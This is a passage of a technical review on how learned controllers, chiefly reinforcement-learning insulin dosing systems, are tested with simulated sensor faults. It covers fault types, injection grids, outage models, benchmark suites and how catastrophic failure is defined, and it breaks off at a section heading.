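# Evaluation metrics for learned controllers under sensor faults in safety-critical settings

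## What is measured when a learned controller is tested with faulty sensors?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions, such as a thermostat or an aircraft autopilot. Engineers design most controllers by hand, but a learned controller is produced by training. It is usually a neural network, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more. Researchers have trained controllers this way to dose insulin, keep aircraft apart, drive cars, move robots, and heat and cool buildings.

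Learned controllers act on sensor readings, which can be faulty. A sensor fault is a deviation from the true value that goes beyond the sensor's normal noise, such as a reading that is steadily too high. To find out what a fault would do, testers run the controller in a simulator, corrupt the readings on purpose, and measure the condition of the controlled system, such as a patient or an aircraft, to see whether it comes to harm. The size of the sensor's error matters only through the actions it leads to, and the same error can be harmless or dangerous depending on when it occurs.

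Automated insulin delivery is the best-documented case. People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can cause coma or death within hours.

### One turn of the loop

An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and a pump. The system is a closed loop because the pump's doses change the glucose that the sensor measures next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes this loop for simulated patients with a glucose reading every five minutes.

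At each moment the patient has a true state, the body's actual physical condition, which their simulator describes with 13 numbers. The sensor turns one aspect of that state into an observation, a whole number between 40 and 400 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per deciliter). The controller takes in the last four hours of observations, 48 of them, together with the insulin doses of the same period, and computes an action: the size of the next dose. The dose and any food then carry the body to its next true state, and the cycle starts again. With x for the true state, o for the observation, a for the dose and m for food, and with a step added for the fault:

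```
o(t)   = fault[ sensor[ x(t) ] ]
a(t)   = controller[ last 48 observations, last 48 doses ]
x(t+1) = body[ x(t), a(t), m(t) ]
```

The fault step changes nothing when the sensor is healthy. A faulty sensor introduces an error in the first line, which reaches the patient through the second and third lines.

A single wrong sensor reading can harm a patient hours after the sensor recovers. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 120 mg/dL, but the sensor shows 200 for one reading. A simple dosing rule targets 140 and divides the excess by the patient's correction factor, the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers glucose. This factor is about 36 mg/dL for one of the simulator's virtual adults, so the rule gives (200 − 140) / 36, or 1.7 units. With the correct reading, it would have given none. Five minutes later, the sensor has recovered and shows roughly 120 because the insulin has not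 started to work. Rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to begin working and one to two hours to peak (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). Over the next few hours, the patient's glucose falls toward 60, which is dangerously low.

In this example, every reading after the first was accurate, but each differed from what it would have been without the fault. The controller can stop the pump but cannot remove insulin already delivered. If the controller has a four-hour memory, the false 200 also stays among its inputs for the next 47 readings and can distort those doses directly. If the sensor had stuck at 200, this crude rule would have given 1.7 units every five minutes, or about 20 units in an hour.

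### Why recorded data cannot stand in for the loop

In a simpler test, a researcher hides the next half hour of a patient's recording and scores how closely a model predicts it. This prediction error is easy to compute and needs no simulator, but it doesn't show how the patient would respond to the model's doses, because the recorded readings followed doses that someone else chose.

Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, measured how misleading evaluations of glucose forecasters can be. They compared two forecasters on ten virtual adults: an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) trained on simulated records, and the rule-based forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin system that people assemble themselves. On held-out records, the LSTM's root mean squared error half an hour ahead was 11.57 mg/dL, compared with 18.46 mg/dL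 for Loop.

The team then used each forecaster to choose mealtime doses. After every meal, the control program drew 50 candidate doses at random, used the forecaster to make a four-hour prediction for each, and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk. The forecasters' ranking reversed in this test, as patients' glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for a median of 77.14% of the time with the network, compared with 86.20% with Loop. Patients also had more low glucose with the network.

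The cause was the training records, in which simulated patients followed the usual rule of taking more insulin with bigger meals. Food and insulin nearly always rose together, so the network never learned what either does alone. Given insulin without food, or food without insulin, it underestimated the effect or got the direction wrong. The network's error at four hours was 22.73 mg/dL for combinations of food and insulin like those in training and 62.83 mg/dL for other combinations, while Loop's error hardly changed (48.69 and 50.40 mg/dL). A controller that searches over doses will repeatedly need predictions for unusual combinations, which are rare in recorded data.

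The comparison used one network, ten simulated adults and working sensors, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that learned forecasters are worse in general. But the problem should, if anything, be more serious in fault testing. A fault produces doses that no sensible patient or doctor would have chosen, and these doses lead to bodily states that ordinary records barely cover.

### Scoring on the true state

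In a simulator, the tester knows both the true state and the controller's observations. Safety has to be scored on the true state. A controller's own logs contain the observations, and a safety score computed from them can be wrong when a sensor fault makes them differ from the true state.

One reason is that the simulated monitor reports no value below 40 mg/dL, so true glucose levels of 39, 20 and 5 all appear as 40. Fox and colleagues count a run as a catastrophic failure when glucose falls below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery becomes highly unlikely. The monitor's readings can never meet that condition, so a failure rate calculated from them alone would be zero for any controller.

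Sensor faults make scores computed from the observations less reliable. If a glucose sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high and the controller holds the reading at 120 all day, the observations show a full day in the healthy range while the patient's true glucose is 60. A more skillful controller would follow the false reading more closely and score higher on the observations.

A tester can also give the true state to a reference controller, called an oracle controller, which then acts without relying on sensors. No real device could work this way, but the gap between the oracle and the ordinary controller roughly indicates how much performance is lost because the ordinary controller has to infer the patient's condition from imperfect readings.

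### Glucose ranges and the risk score

Clinicians treat glucose levels of 70 to 180 mg/dL as the healthy range, with hypoglycemia below it and hyperglycemia above it. The most common summary of glucose control is "time in range", the share of time a patient spends within these limits. It doesn't measure how far outside the range a patient goes, so an hour at 65 mg/dL counts the same as an hour at 25.

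A risk function repairs some of this by giving every glucose value a penalty. Fox and colleagues used one that Magni and coworkers had proposed in 2007. For a glucose value b in mg/dL, with ln for the natural logarithm:

```
risk(b) = 10 × [ 3.5506 × ( (ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932 ) ]²
```

The penalty is zero near 139 mg/dL and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280, so a fall of about 70 adds the same penalty as a rise of about 140. Below 70 it climbs steeply, to 84 at 40 mg/dL, 211 at 20 and 670 at 5. This is another reason to score on the true state, since a patient at 20 whose monitor shows 40 would otherwise receive a penalty of 84 instead of 211.

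Anyone who reuses the formula should check the constants. The paper prints the first one as 3.35506 and omits the inner bracket. As printed, the formula has its minimum near 3 mg/dL, so a controller trained on it would earn its best reward by driving the patient's glucose to a fatal level. The reported scores are far too low to have come from that version, so the error is probably in the text, not the code. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* restores the bracket but keeps 3.35506, which gives about 22 at the two reference points where the stated value is 25. Other studies use a different function, the Clarke risk index, which is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL, and risk scores from the two functions are not comparable.

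### Rollouts, seeds and the running case

A rollout, or episode, is one simulated run of a controller from start to end. Its result depends on two random seeds, which are numbers that start a computer's random-number generator. The training seed fixes the randomness of training, such as the network's starting weights, and so determines which controller results. The evaluation seed determines when the patient eats, how much, and what noise the sensor adds during a test rollout. A hundred rollouts of one controller with different evaluation seeds show how it copes with varied meals and sensor noise, but not how a controller from a second training run would perform.

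The 2020 study used both kinds on a scale that was unusual for its time. Its 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) came with an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Each patient had up to three meals and three snacks a day, at random times and in random amounts. Fox and colleagues trained controllers for each patient from three seeds and tested each controller on 100 ten-day rollouts, using evaluation seeds not used in training. Each method was therefore tested on 9,000 rollouts, or 90,000 simulated days.

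The comparison covered seven methods. PID is a standard hand-designed controller that responds to how far glucose is from a target, the accumulated distance, and the rate of change. Basal-bolus imitates a careful patient who takes steady background insulin and calculates an extra dose for each meal. PID with meals combines the two. RL-Scratch is a learned controller trained separately for each patient, and RL-Trans starts from a controller trained on another patient and adjusts it. RL with meals adds calculated meal doses to the learned controller. RL-Oracle receives the true state.

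| Method | Told of meals? | Median risk | Time 70–180 (%) | Time below 70 (%) | Time above 180 (%) | Rollouts with catastrophic failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | no | 8.86 | 71.68 | 1.98 | 24.71 | 0.12 |
| RL-Scratch | no | 6.50 | 72.68 | 0.73 | 26.17 | 0.07 |
| RL-Trans | no | 6.83 | 71.91 | 1.04 | 26.60 | 0.22 |
| Basal-bolus | yes | 8.34 | 71.09 | 2.60 | 23.85 | 0.26 |
| PID with meals | yes | 8.31 | 76.54 | 3.23 | 18.74 | 0.00 |
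| RL with meals | yes | 4.24 | 77.12 | 0.00 | 22.36 | 0.00 |
| RL-Oracle | has the true state | 3.58 | 78.78 | 0.00 | 21.22 | 0.01 |

All columns except the last are medians, and the last, which covers catastrophic failures, does not track them. RL-Trans beats PID on median risk and on time below 70, yet 20 of its 9,000 rollouts ended in catastrophic failure, against about 11 for PID. A gap that small could be due to chance, but a reader could not have predicted it from the medians. The oracle's advantage over RL-Scratch, 3.58 against 6.50, is a fair first estimate of how much noisy readings and unannounced meals degrade control, although the oracle's different network design may account for some of the difference.

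The study's best-known result, reported in its abstract, is that median risk fell by nearly half, from 8.34 to 4.24. Those figures are for basal-bolus and RL with meals respectively, both of which use information about when the patient eats. Without that information, the improvement over PID was about 27%. Later papers have blurred this distinction. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites the halving and adds that the method spares patients from estimating their carbohydrates. The abstract also reports that total time in hypoglycemia fell from 4,610 days to 6, which is hard to reconcile with the full results. For RL with meals, the upper quartile of time below 70 was 0.9%, so a quarter of the 9,000 ten-day rollouts spent at least that share of their time below 70, which adds up to at least about 200 days.

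Fox and colleagues injected no sensor faults. Their monitor had ordinary noise and a limited range, and the catastrophic failures in the table still occurred. The study is useful for fault testing because it quantifies how the choice of test changed the number of failures found.

### Learned insulin control in 2025 and 2026

Insulin systems in everyday use still rely on people to announce meals and exercise, Isaacs reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* (October 2026). Designed algorithms such as PID dominate the commercial products, while learned controllers continue to perform well in simulators. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) reports a median time in range of 87.45% without meal announcements, and Huang and colleagues reached 72.51% in virtual adults. The test conditions differed, so the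 two figures are a poor basis for ranking the controllers.

Neural networks have also dosed insulin in people, mostly as compact copies of designed controllers. In one pilot that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, a network achieved 86.1% time in range, against 87.5% for the established algorithm, using a sixth of the computation. In another pilot, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent 66.4% of the time in range during a week on a fully automated system, against 63.3% on their usual care. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomized trials of AI-assisted dosing of all kinds. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycemia, but the trials were small and short, so rare failures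 would probably not appear in them.

Reinforcement learning has progressed less. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial in 16 patients, without a comparison group, in which average glucose fell and no severe hypoglycemia occurred. According to a registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2024), the University of Virginia planned a trial in 16 adults with type 1 diabetes, starting in February 2025, of a mealtime component trained by reinforcement learning. The trial's main outcome is time in range as measured by a continuous glucose monitor, the same kind of device that supplies the controller's readings. Outside a simulator, the true state is seldom available to check those readings, and no ethics board would let researchers falsify a patient's readings to test the pump's response.

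## Which sensor faults should a test suite contain?

Testers can falsify a simulated patient's readings as often as they like, so they must choose which errors to test. A glucose sensor might read 5 mg/dL too high for one step or 100 mg/dL too low all night, and the error might start at dinner or at 3 a.m. A test suite is a fixed list of fault conditions chosen from these possibilities. The choice matters because a controller that copes with one list may fail on another.

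### Seven kinds of fault

Seven formulas cover most sensor faults. Write y(t) for the reading that a healthy sensor would give at step t, ordinary noise included, and o(t) for the observation that reaches the controller. From the step s at which a fault begins until it ends:

```
bias:          o(t) = y(t) + b
gain error:    o(t) = g × y(t)
drift:         o(t) = y(t) + r × (t − s)
stuck value:   o(t) = y(s)
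dropout:       o(t) = missing
delay:         o(t) = y(t − k)
excess noise:  o(t) = y(t) + e(t)
```

Here b, g and r set the size of the error, k is a number of steps, and e(t) is a random number that averages zero. A spike is a large bias that lasts one step.

A bias and a gain error can produce the same reading at one glucose level and different readings at others. At a true 120 mg/dL, a sensor with a bias of +60 and a sensor with a gain of 1.5 both read 180. At 60, the biased sensor reads a healthy 120 and the one with the gain error reads 90. At 240, the gain error is worse, giving a reading of 360 compared with 300 for the bias. The simple dosing rule from the previous section would give 6.1 units for the gain error and 4.4 for the bias, when the correct dose is 2.8.

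Drift is hard to notice because it starts from zero. A check for sudden jumps catches the start of a large bias, but a drift of 1 mg/dL per reading looks like an ordinary slow rise and adds 48 mg/dL in four hours. Any formula for drift also has to keep readings within the device's limits. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) models an aircraft sensor whose reading shrinks steadily and stops at zero. With a glucose monitor, a downward drift would stop at 40 mg/dL.

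A stuck-value fault has no magnitude for the tester to set. The reading is correct when the fault begins, and the error grows only as the true state moves away from it. In a closed loop, the controller can cause that movement. If a glucose sensor is stuck at 200, every insulin dose lowers the patient's true glucose and increases the error.

For dropout, the tester must decide whether to replace the missing reading with a zero, the last good value, or a flag that marks the gap. This choice can change which fault is being tested. Repeating the last good value turns dropout into a stuck value. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) simulates a failed sensor as a queue length of zero, which is also the correct reading for an empty lane.

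Delay produces an error only while the true state is changing. If glucose falls by 5 mg/dL every five minutes, a delay of three readings makes the reported value 15 mg/dL too high, and the controller is slow to cut the insulin. Excess noise can change the average dose even when the noise itself averages zero. Suppose true glucose is 140 mg/dL, the target of the simple dosing rule, and the noise adds or subtracts 36 mg/dL with equal chance. The rule gives one unit for each high reading and nothing for each low one, since it cannot remove insulin. The patient receives an average of half a unit per reading but needs none.

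### The settings of an injection

A formula for a sensor error becomes a fault condition once the tester specifies which sensor fails, how large the error is, when it starts, what state the system is in at that moment, and how long the error lasts.

The first setting is trivial with a single glucose sensor, but it can determine the result in aircraft, which carry several copies of important sensors. Bozzano and colleagues studied a hand-designed flight controller with three copies of each sensor and a voter. If exactly one pair of readings agrees within a tolerance, the voter passes on the midpoint of that pair. If all three agree or all three disagree, it passes on their average. A three-digit code sets which copies are faulty, giving eight combinations.

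Suppose the true airspeed is 230 meters per second. If one sensor copy has drifted down to 200, the two healthy copies agree and the controller receives 230. If two copies have drifted down to 200 at the same rate, they agree with each other, and the voting formula gives the controller 200. A test suite would miss this weakness if it failed sensors only one at a time. It would also miss it if it gave each faulty copy its own large random noise, because the faulty copies would seldom agree.

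### The grid of 882 runs

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-documented set of fault injections for insulin systems. It used two hand-designed controllers and two patient simulators, with ten virtual patients per simulator. Each run represented a night without meals or exercise, lasted 12.5 hours (150 five-minute steps), and contained one temporary fault.

The grid combines 3 start times, 3 durations, 7 initial glucose values and 14 fault values, so each patient goes through 3 × 3 × 7 × 14 = 882 runs. Seven of the fault values apply to the glucose value that the controller uses and seven to the insulin rate that it sends to the pump:

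| Change | Glucose value (mg/dL) | Insulin rate | Runs per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | repeat the old value | repeat the old value | 63 |
| Add | 32 or 64 | 0.5 or 1 | 126 |
| Subtract | 32 or 64 | 0.5 or 1 | 126 |
| Maximum | 175 | 2 | 63 |
| Minimum | 80 | 0 | 63 |

The grid combines each fault value with all 63 combinations of start time, duration and initial glucose. Only the faults in the glucose column simulate a faulty sensor, so there are 441 sensor-fault runs per patient. Of the seven fault types defined by the formulas, these runs include only biases and stuck values, and leave out gain error, drift, dropout, delay and excess noise.

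Across all 20 patients, 6,545 of the 17,640 runs took glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. The share was 36.6% in one simulator and 37.6% in the other. (The paper gives 38.3% for the first, which does not fit its own count of 3,230 runs out of 8,820.)

These averages hide large differences. An earlier study, *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), used a grid of the same size and found that the share of runs ending in a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across ten patients. The results of a suite run on one or two patients could therefore depend heavily on which patients were chosen. Faults that raised the glucose value or the insulin rate to its maximum were among the most damaging, because the extra insulin kept acting after the fault had ended. After faults that lowered either value, the controller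 could often catch up by giving more insulin. For about half of the fault types, hazards became more common as the initial glucose rose.

In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard occurred before the fault. Without a fault-free run from the same starting point, a tester would blame the sensor for these hazards.

The grid needs some changes before it suits sensor faults. Its seven glucose values are the patient's levels at the start of the run, and if the fault begins hours later, a working controller may already have brought all seven cases close to its target. A tester who wants to know what a fault does to a patient at 80 mg/dL should trigger it when glucose is at 80. The runs also leave out meals, so they don't cover a sensor that fails an hour after a large mealtime dose, when several units of insulin are still active.

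It also matters where the fault is injected. In *KnowSafe*, the fault altered the glucose value inside the controller, while the separate safety program being tested received clean readings. That is a fair model of a software error, but a faulty sensor would send the same false value to both. The program's main result, that it prevented 92.8% of the hazards, is therefore weak evidence about sensor faults.

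### How long a sensor stays down

A sensor that has just failed is likely to be down at the next step as well. The simplest model of this has two states, working and failed, and two numbers: p, the chance that a working sensor fails at the next step, and r, the chance that a failed one recovers. Rodrigues and Azevedo set p to 1% and r to 5%. In the long run, failures and recoveries must balance:

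```
share working × p = share failed × r
share failed      = p / (p + r) = 0.01 / 0.06 = 1/6
average outage    = 1 / r       = 1 / 0.05    = 20 steps
```

Dividing both chances by ten leaves the sensor down for the same sixth of the time but lengthens the average outage to 200 steps. For a glucose sensor that gives a reading every five minutes, that is nearly 17 hours, while a controller like that of Fox and colleagues remembers only 48 readings, or four hours. For comparison, the first column below shows what happens when each reading has an independent one-in-six chance of going missing.

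| | Independent losses | p = 1%, r = 5% | p = 0.1%, r = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readings lost | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Average outage | 6 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Chance that an outage lasts at least 48 readings | practically 0 | 9% | 79% |
| Outages in a ten-day rollout | about 400 | about 24 | 2 or 3 |

When readings are lost independently, the controller nearly always has a good reading from the last few minutes. In the last column, most outages leave it with no good readings in memory. A suite described only as having "17% of readings missing" could match any of the three cases.

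Long outages are also infrequent, so a rollout's outcome depends more on chance. In the last column, about 6% of ten-day rollouts that begin with a working sensor would contain no outage.

Rodrigues and Azevedo ran both settings on a simulated intersection, with controllers that had met such failures in training. They compared two networks, one of them trained with a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The failures hit either the sensors of single lanes or the combined signal for a whole group of lanes. With working sensors, the average trip took 202 seconds. With failures, the averages and standard deviations over ten runs were:

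| Failure and network | 20-step outages (seconds) | 200-step outages (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Single lanes, plain network | 314.5 ± 13.1 | 258.6 ± 18.2 |
| Single lanes, random switching-off | 222.3 ± 3.0 | 233.4 ± 7.5 |
| Groups of lanes, plain network | 355.0 ± 18.2 | 436.8 ± 52.5 |
| Groups of lanes, random switching-off | 286.3 ± 13.7 | 280.8 ± 31.0 |

Longer outages raised the average in two cases and lowered it in two, but the spread between runs grew in all four and nearly tripled in one. Ten runs per case are few for measuring spread, though one would expect it to grow when a few long outages replace many short ones. The bad runs matter most for a patient, while the average may be what matters for travel times.

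### A bound on the cost of lost readings

*When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar split between average and spread mathematically. In its failure model, each sensor follows its own two-state process, working or failed, and so does each group of sensors that shares, say, a power line. A reading arrives only when both the sensor and its group are working, so one group failure removes several readings at once.

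They then asked how much future reward a controller loses when it acts on the remaining readings. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the total loss obeys

```
loss ≤ M + C × min{ √[ 2τ / (1 − γ²) × ln(2/δ) ] + (4/3) × τ × ln(2/δ) ,  1 / (1 − γ) }

M ≤ Lq × Lp / (1 − γ) × sum over sensors of (share of time down × average size of reading)
```

M is the average loss. Lp measures how sharply the controller's actions change with its observations, and Lq measures how sharply future reward changes with the action. C is the largest loss that one step can cause. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the current condition of the sensors and the system no longer helps predict their condition later. τ is therefore long when outages are long.

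The limit on the average loss depends on the share of time the sensor is down but not on τ. Outage length affects only the second term, which limits how far a single run can exceed the average. Two test suites with the same share of missing readings therefore have the same limit on average loss, even if one has far longer outages.

However, the bound is too loose to choose between such suites. At 95% confidence and with γ at 0.99, the value in the study's experiments, the second term reaches its ceiling of C / (1 − γ) once the mixing time τ exceeds about 9 steps. This ceiling corresponds to the largest possible loss at every step. A single sensor with p = 1% and r = 5% has a mixing time of 31 steps, and the tenfold slower version has one of about 315, so the bound is at its ceiling for both. The bound also requires failures to be unrelated to the state of the system, so it doesn't cover a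 sensor that fails more often in dangerous conditions.

The experiments used four simulated walking and running bodies, several network designs and eight training seeds. When all sensors worked, a plain network that uses only the current observation often earned the most reward. When sensors failed, that network lost the most reward on average, and a transformer, which can draw on any of its stored recent observations, had the highest median reward on all four bodies. Someone who tested only with working sensors would often have picked a controller that copes badly with faults.

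It is less clear that the experiments tested lasting failures, although the abstract describes them as "temporally persistent". At each step, a working sensor had a 1% chance of failing and a working group of sensors had a 55% chance, while a failed sensor or group had a 90% chance of recovering. At these rates, a sensor is down 39% of the time, but the average outage lasts only 1.1 steps. Outages would have been longer, averaging 1.6 steps, if every reading had gone missing independently at the same overall rate. A controller with a short memory therefore nearly always had a recent reading to use.

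The controller also received a flag for every missing reading, and the team measured reward rather than falls or damage. The results support giving a controller some memory when readings drop out briefly. They offer little guidance on sensors that fail for an hour or keep sending plausible but wrong values.

### What the general suites offer

General test suites save testers from inventing faults for every project. An early one accompanied *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The suite adds delays, noise and other practical difficulties to simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid walk, and it can make sensors stick or drop out. The team delayed observations by up to 20 steps, and both learning algorithms they tried performed worse as the delay grew. The suite can also count how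 often a controller breaks safety limits, such as a maximum joint speed.

By default, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained and evaluated the controllers under the same conditions, so their experiments measured how well an algorithm learns to handle a delay, not how a trained controller performs when a delay first appears. The difference can be large. In the traffic study, a controller trained without sensor failures sometimes performed extremely poorly when they occurred, while one trained with them did much better. Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 suite, expanded the choice to more than sixty tasks, with disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the simulated environment.

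The most complete list of faults comes from forecasting research. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting models on eight faults in four sets of real recordings, including wind-turbine and air-quality data. Each fault has a severity between 0 and 1. At full severity, drift reaches 0.75 standard deviations of the signal, noise reaches 1 and a spike reaches 7.5. At that severity, attenuation also reduces the signal to a quarter of its amplitude, a stuck sensor stays frozen for the whole input window, and missing data remove half the window. The other two faults stretch or compress time.

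Windmann and colleagues also defined seven related fault types for training only, so that a model cannot score well just by having trained on the test faults. Testers of controllers could keep training and test faults separate in the same way. A controller trained on biases of 32 and 64 mg/dL should be tested on drifts and stuck values, or its score may reflect memorization more than robustness. In Windmann and colleagues' results, too, the forecasters with the lowest error on clean data were not always the best under faults.

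The suite leaves out closed-loop effects on purpose. The fault changes what the forecaster receives, while the recorded future stays the same.

| Test | Sensor faults | System tested | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2023) | bias, stuck value | hand-designed insulin controllers | glucose outside 70–180 mg/dL |
| Rodrigues and Azevedo | dropout, shown as zero | learned traffic signals | travel time |
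| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | delay, noise, dropout, stuck value | learned controllers of simulated bodies | reward |
| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | dropout with a flag | learned controllers of simulated bodies | reward |
| Windmann and colleagues | drift, attenuation, noise, spike, stuck value, dropout, timing | forecasters | prediction error |

Only the insulin grid has a main score based on harm, and its controllers were not learned.

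### A learned insulin controller with a failing sensor

In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) tested RL4BG, Fox and colleagues' published code for a learned insulin controller, with faulty sensor readings. They used two classes of malfunction, which could arise by accident or through tampering. The first is a worst-case sensor failure, and the second consists of subtler errors that last longer and are harder to notice.

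They concluded that such controllers "may be vulnerable" to abnormal readings. *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, 2026), an updated version, drops the "may" and calls for training methods that prepare controllers for hostile inputs. The conclusion concerns one controller and does not establish that learned controllers are more fragile than hand-designed ones. The OpenAPS software in the 2021 grid, a hand-designed system with built-in safety limits, also failed in a third of the runs.

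The choice of classes makes sense for any suite. A total failure is easy to detect, and the controller can respond by stopping the pump or calling the patient, but a subtle error triggers no alarm, so the controller may go on dosing for hours.

### Random, recorded and worst-case faults

Testers can choose fault conditions at random or on a grid, copy them from records of real devices, or search for the most damaging conditions. These methods measure different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

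A grid or a uniform random draw spreads the tests evenly, which helps to show where a controller is weak, but the overall failure rate depends on the mix of faults tested. The 37% of hazardous runs in *KnowSafe* does not mean that a faulty sensor endangers patients 37% of the time, since nothing suggests that real errors of 32 and 64 mg/dL are equally common. Halving the number of small errors would change the figure even if the controller stayed the same. Windmann and colleagues say that they set the final sizes of several faults to make datasets comparable, not to match how often faults occur in the field, and they advise checking a model against the recorded faults of the system where it will run.

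To estimate the risk to actual patients, a tester needs records of real faults. Zhou and colleagues (2023) count 92 recalls and 2.73 million adverse-event reports for automated insulin systems in the US over about a decade, and they match each type of fault in their grid to actual recalls. Recalls show that a fault can happen, but not how often it happens per day of use, and they seldom include the true glucose during the event. The public patient datasets that the team used rarely include hazards. Records are therefore a better guide to the types of fault than to their frequency, and they may omit the rarest and most serious faults.

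A worst-case test doesn't require knowing how often each fault occurs. The tester sets limits, such as an error of at most 64 mg/dL for at most four hours, and looks for the most harmful fault within them. Automated search can find such faults far faster than a grid search. If the search is thorough and the controller passes, the result covers every milder case within the same limits. But the result depends on those limits, and any insulin controller will fail if they are wide enough. The most harmful fault also differs between controllers, so comparing them requires a shared list of faults as well.

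Zhou and colleagues noted in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers simulate the effects of erroneous glucose readings. For a learned insulin controller, a shared grid is probably the best place to start, because it takes little compute and is easy to repeat. It could keep the 882 runs but divide the 14 fault values among four biases, two gain errors, two drifts, one stuck value, one dropout, two delays and two levels of noise. At least one of the three durations should exceed the controller's memory, and the seven starting states should include a recent meal dose. With the 30 virtual patients and three training seeds of Fox and colleagues, this would take 79,380 rollouts of 12.5 hours, or about 41,000 simulated days, less than half of what they ran for each method.

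## What counts as a catastrophic failure?

Each rollout in such a suite produces a curve of the patient's true glucose, and the tester has to decide which curves count as disasters. The usual tool is a yes-or-no variable, the catastrophic-failure indicator C. Before the test, the tester names a set F of unacceptable states. C then records whether the true state enters F at any step of the rollout:

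```
C = 1   if x(t) lies in F for at least one step t from 0 to T
C = 0   otherwise

failure rate = (C₁ + C₂ + ... + C_N) / N     for N rollouts
```

For Fox and colleagues, F contains every state with glucose below 5 mg/dL. A rollout in which glucose falls to 4 mg/dL gives C = 1, whether it stays there for a minute or an hour. A rollout whose lowest glucose is 6 mg/dL gives C = 0.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the failure indicator as C = c(X, Z), where X is the starting conditions, which the tester can choose, and Z is all the randomness the tester neither sees nor controls. The failure probability is the average of c(X, Z) over both, and the failure rate from N rollouts estimates it. A sensor fault adds a third input, so a failure rate means little if it is reported without the fault condition.

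### One name, several thresholds

Studies of learned insulin controllers define catastrophic failure differently. *Comparing Deterministic and Stochastic Reinforcement Learning for Glucose Regulation* (Timms, Hettiarachchi and Suominen, 2025) counts any run in which glucose leaves the range of 40 to 600 mg/dL, the limits of what the sensor can detect. The table applies three published definitions to three hypothetical rollouts.

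| Study | A run fails if glucose goes | Low of 30 | Low of 8 | High of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | below 5 | no | no | no |
| *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* | below 10 or above 1,000 | no | yes | no |
| Timms and colleagues | below 40 or above 600 | yes | yes | yes |

Timms and colleagues tested two learned controllers on 20 virtual adolescents and adults, with 1,500 one-day runs per patient. The better controller failed in 2.79% of runs for adults and 4.93% for adolescents, and the worse one in 18.37% and 25.6%. RL-Scratch, from the 2020 study, failed in 0.07% of ten-day rollouts. The 4.93% rate is about 70 times RL-Scratch's, but that ratio doesn't measure relative danger, because the studies used different thresholds for catastrophic failure. That difference probably explains much of the gap, but the training methods, meals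 and starting glucose levels differed too, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

Some results hold under any of the three definitions. In *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, the learned controller kept every patient between 50 and 400 mg/dL in all 20 ten-day test runs, so its failure count is zero under all three.

None of the three thresholds marks the point where a patient needs help. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) treats 54 mg/dL as the boundary of severe hypoglycemia. A patient at 30 mg/dL is in a medical emergency, but the 2020 study would not have counted it as a catastrophic failure. Its threshold of 5 mg/dL also relies on the simulator being realistic at glucose levels that few living patients ever reach.

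The same study used stricter limits before the final test. During training, Fox and colleagues gave a controller a large penalty when glucose left the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. When choosing which version of a controller to test, they discarded any that had let glucose leave the range of 30 to 1,000 mg/dL. In the final test, only values below 5 mg/dL counted as failures. A controller that took a patient to 7 mg/dL, or to 1,200, would therefore have received the maximum penalty in training but would not have been counted as failing in the test.

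Thresholds can also apply to the wrong quantity. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) ends an episode when the sensor reading, not the true glucose, falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. On a monitor whose lowest possible reading is 40 mg/dL, the lower limit would never end an episode.

### Collisions and fault

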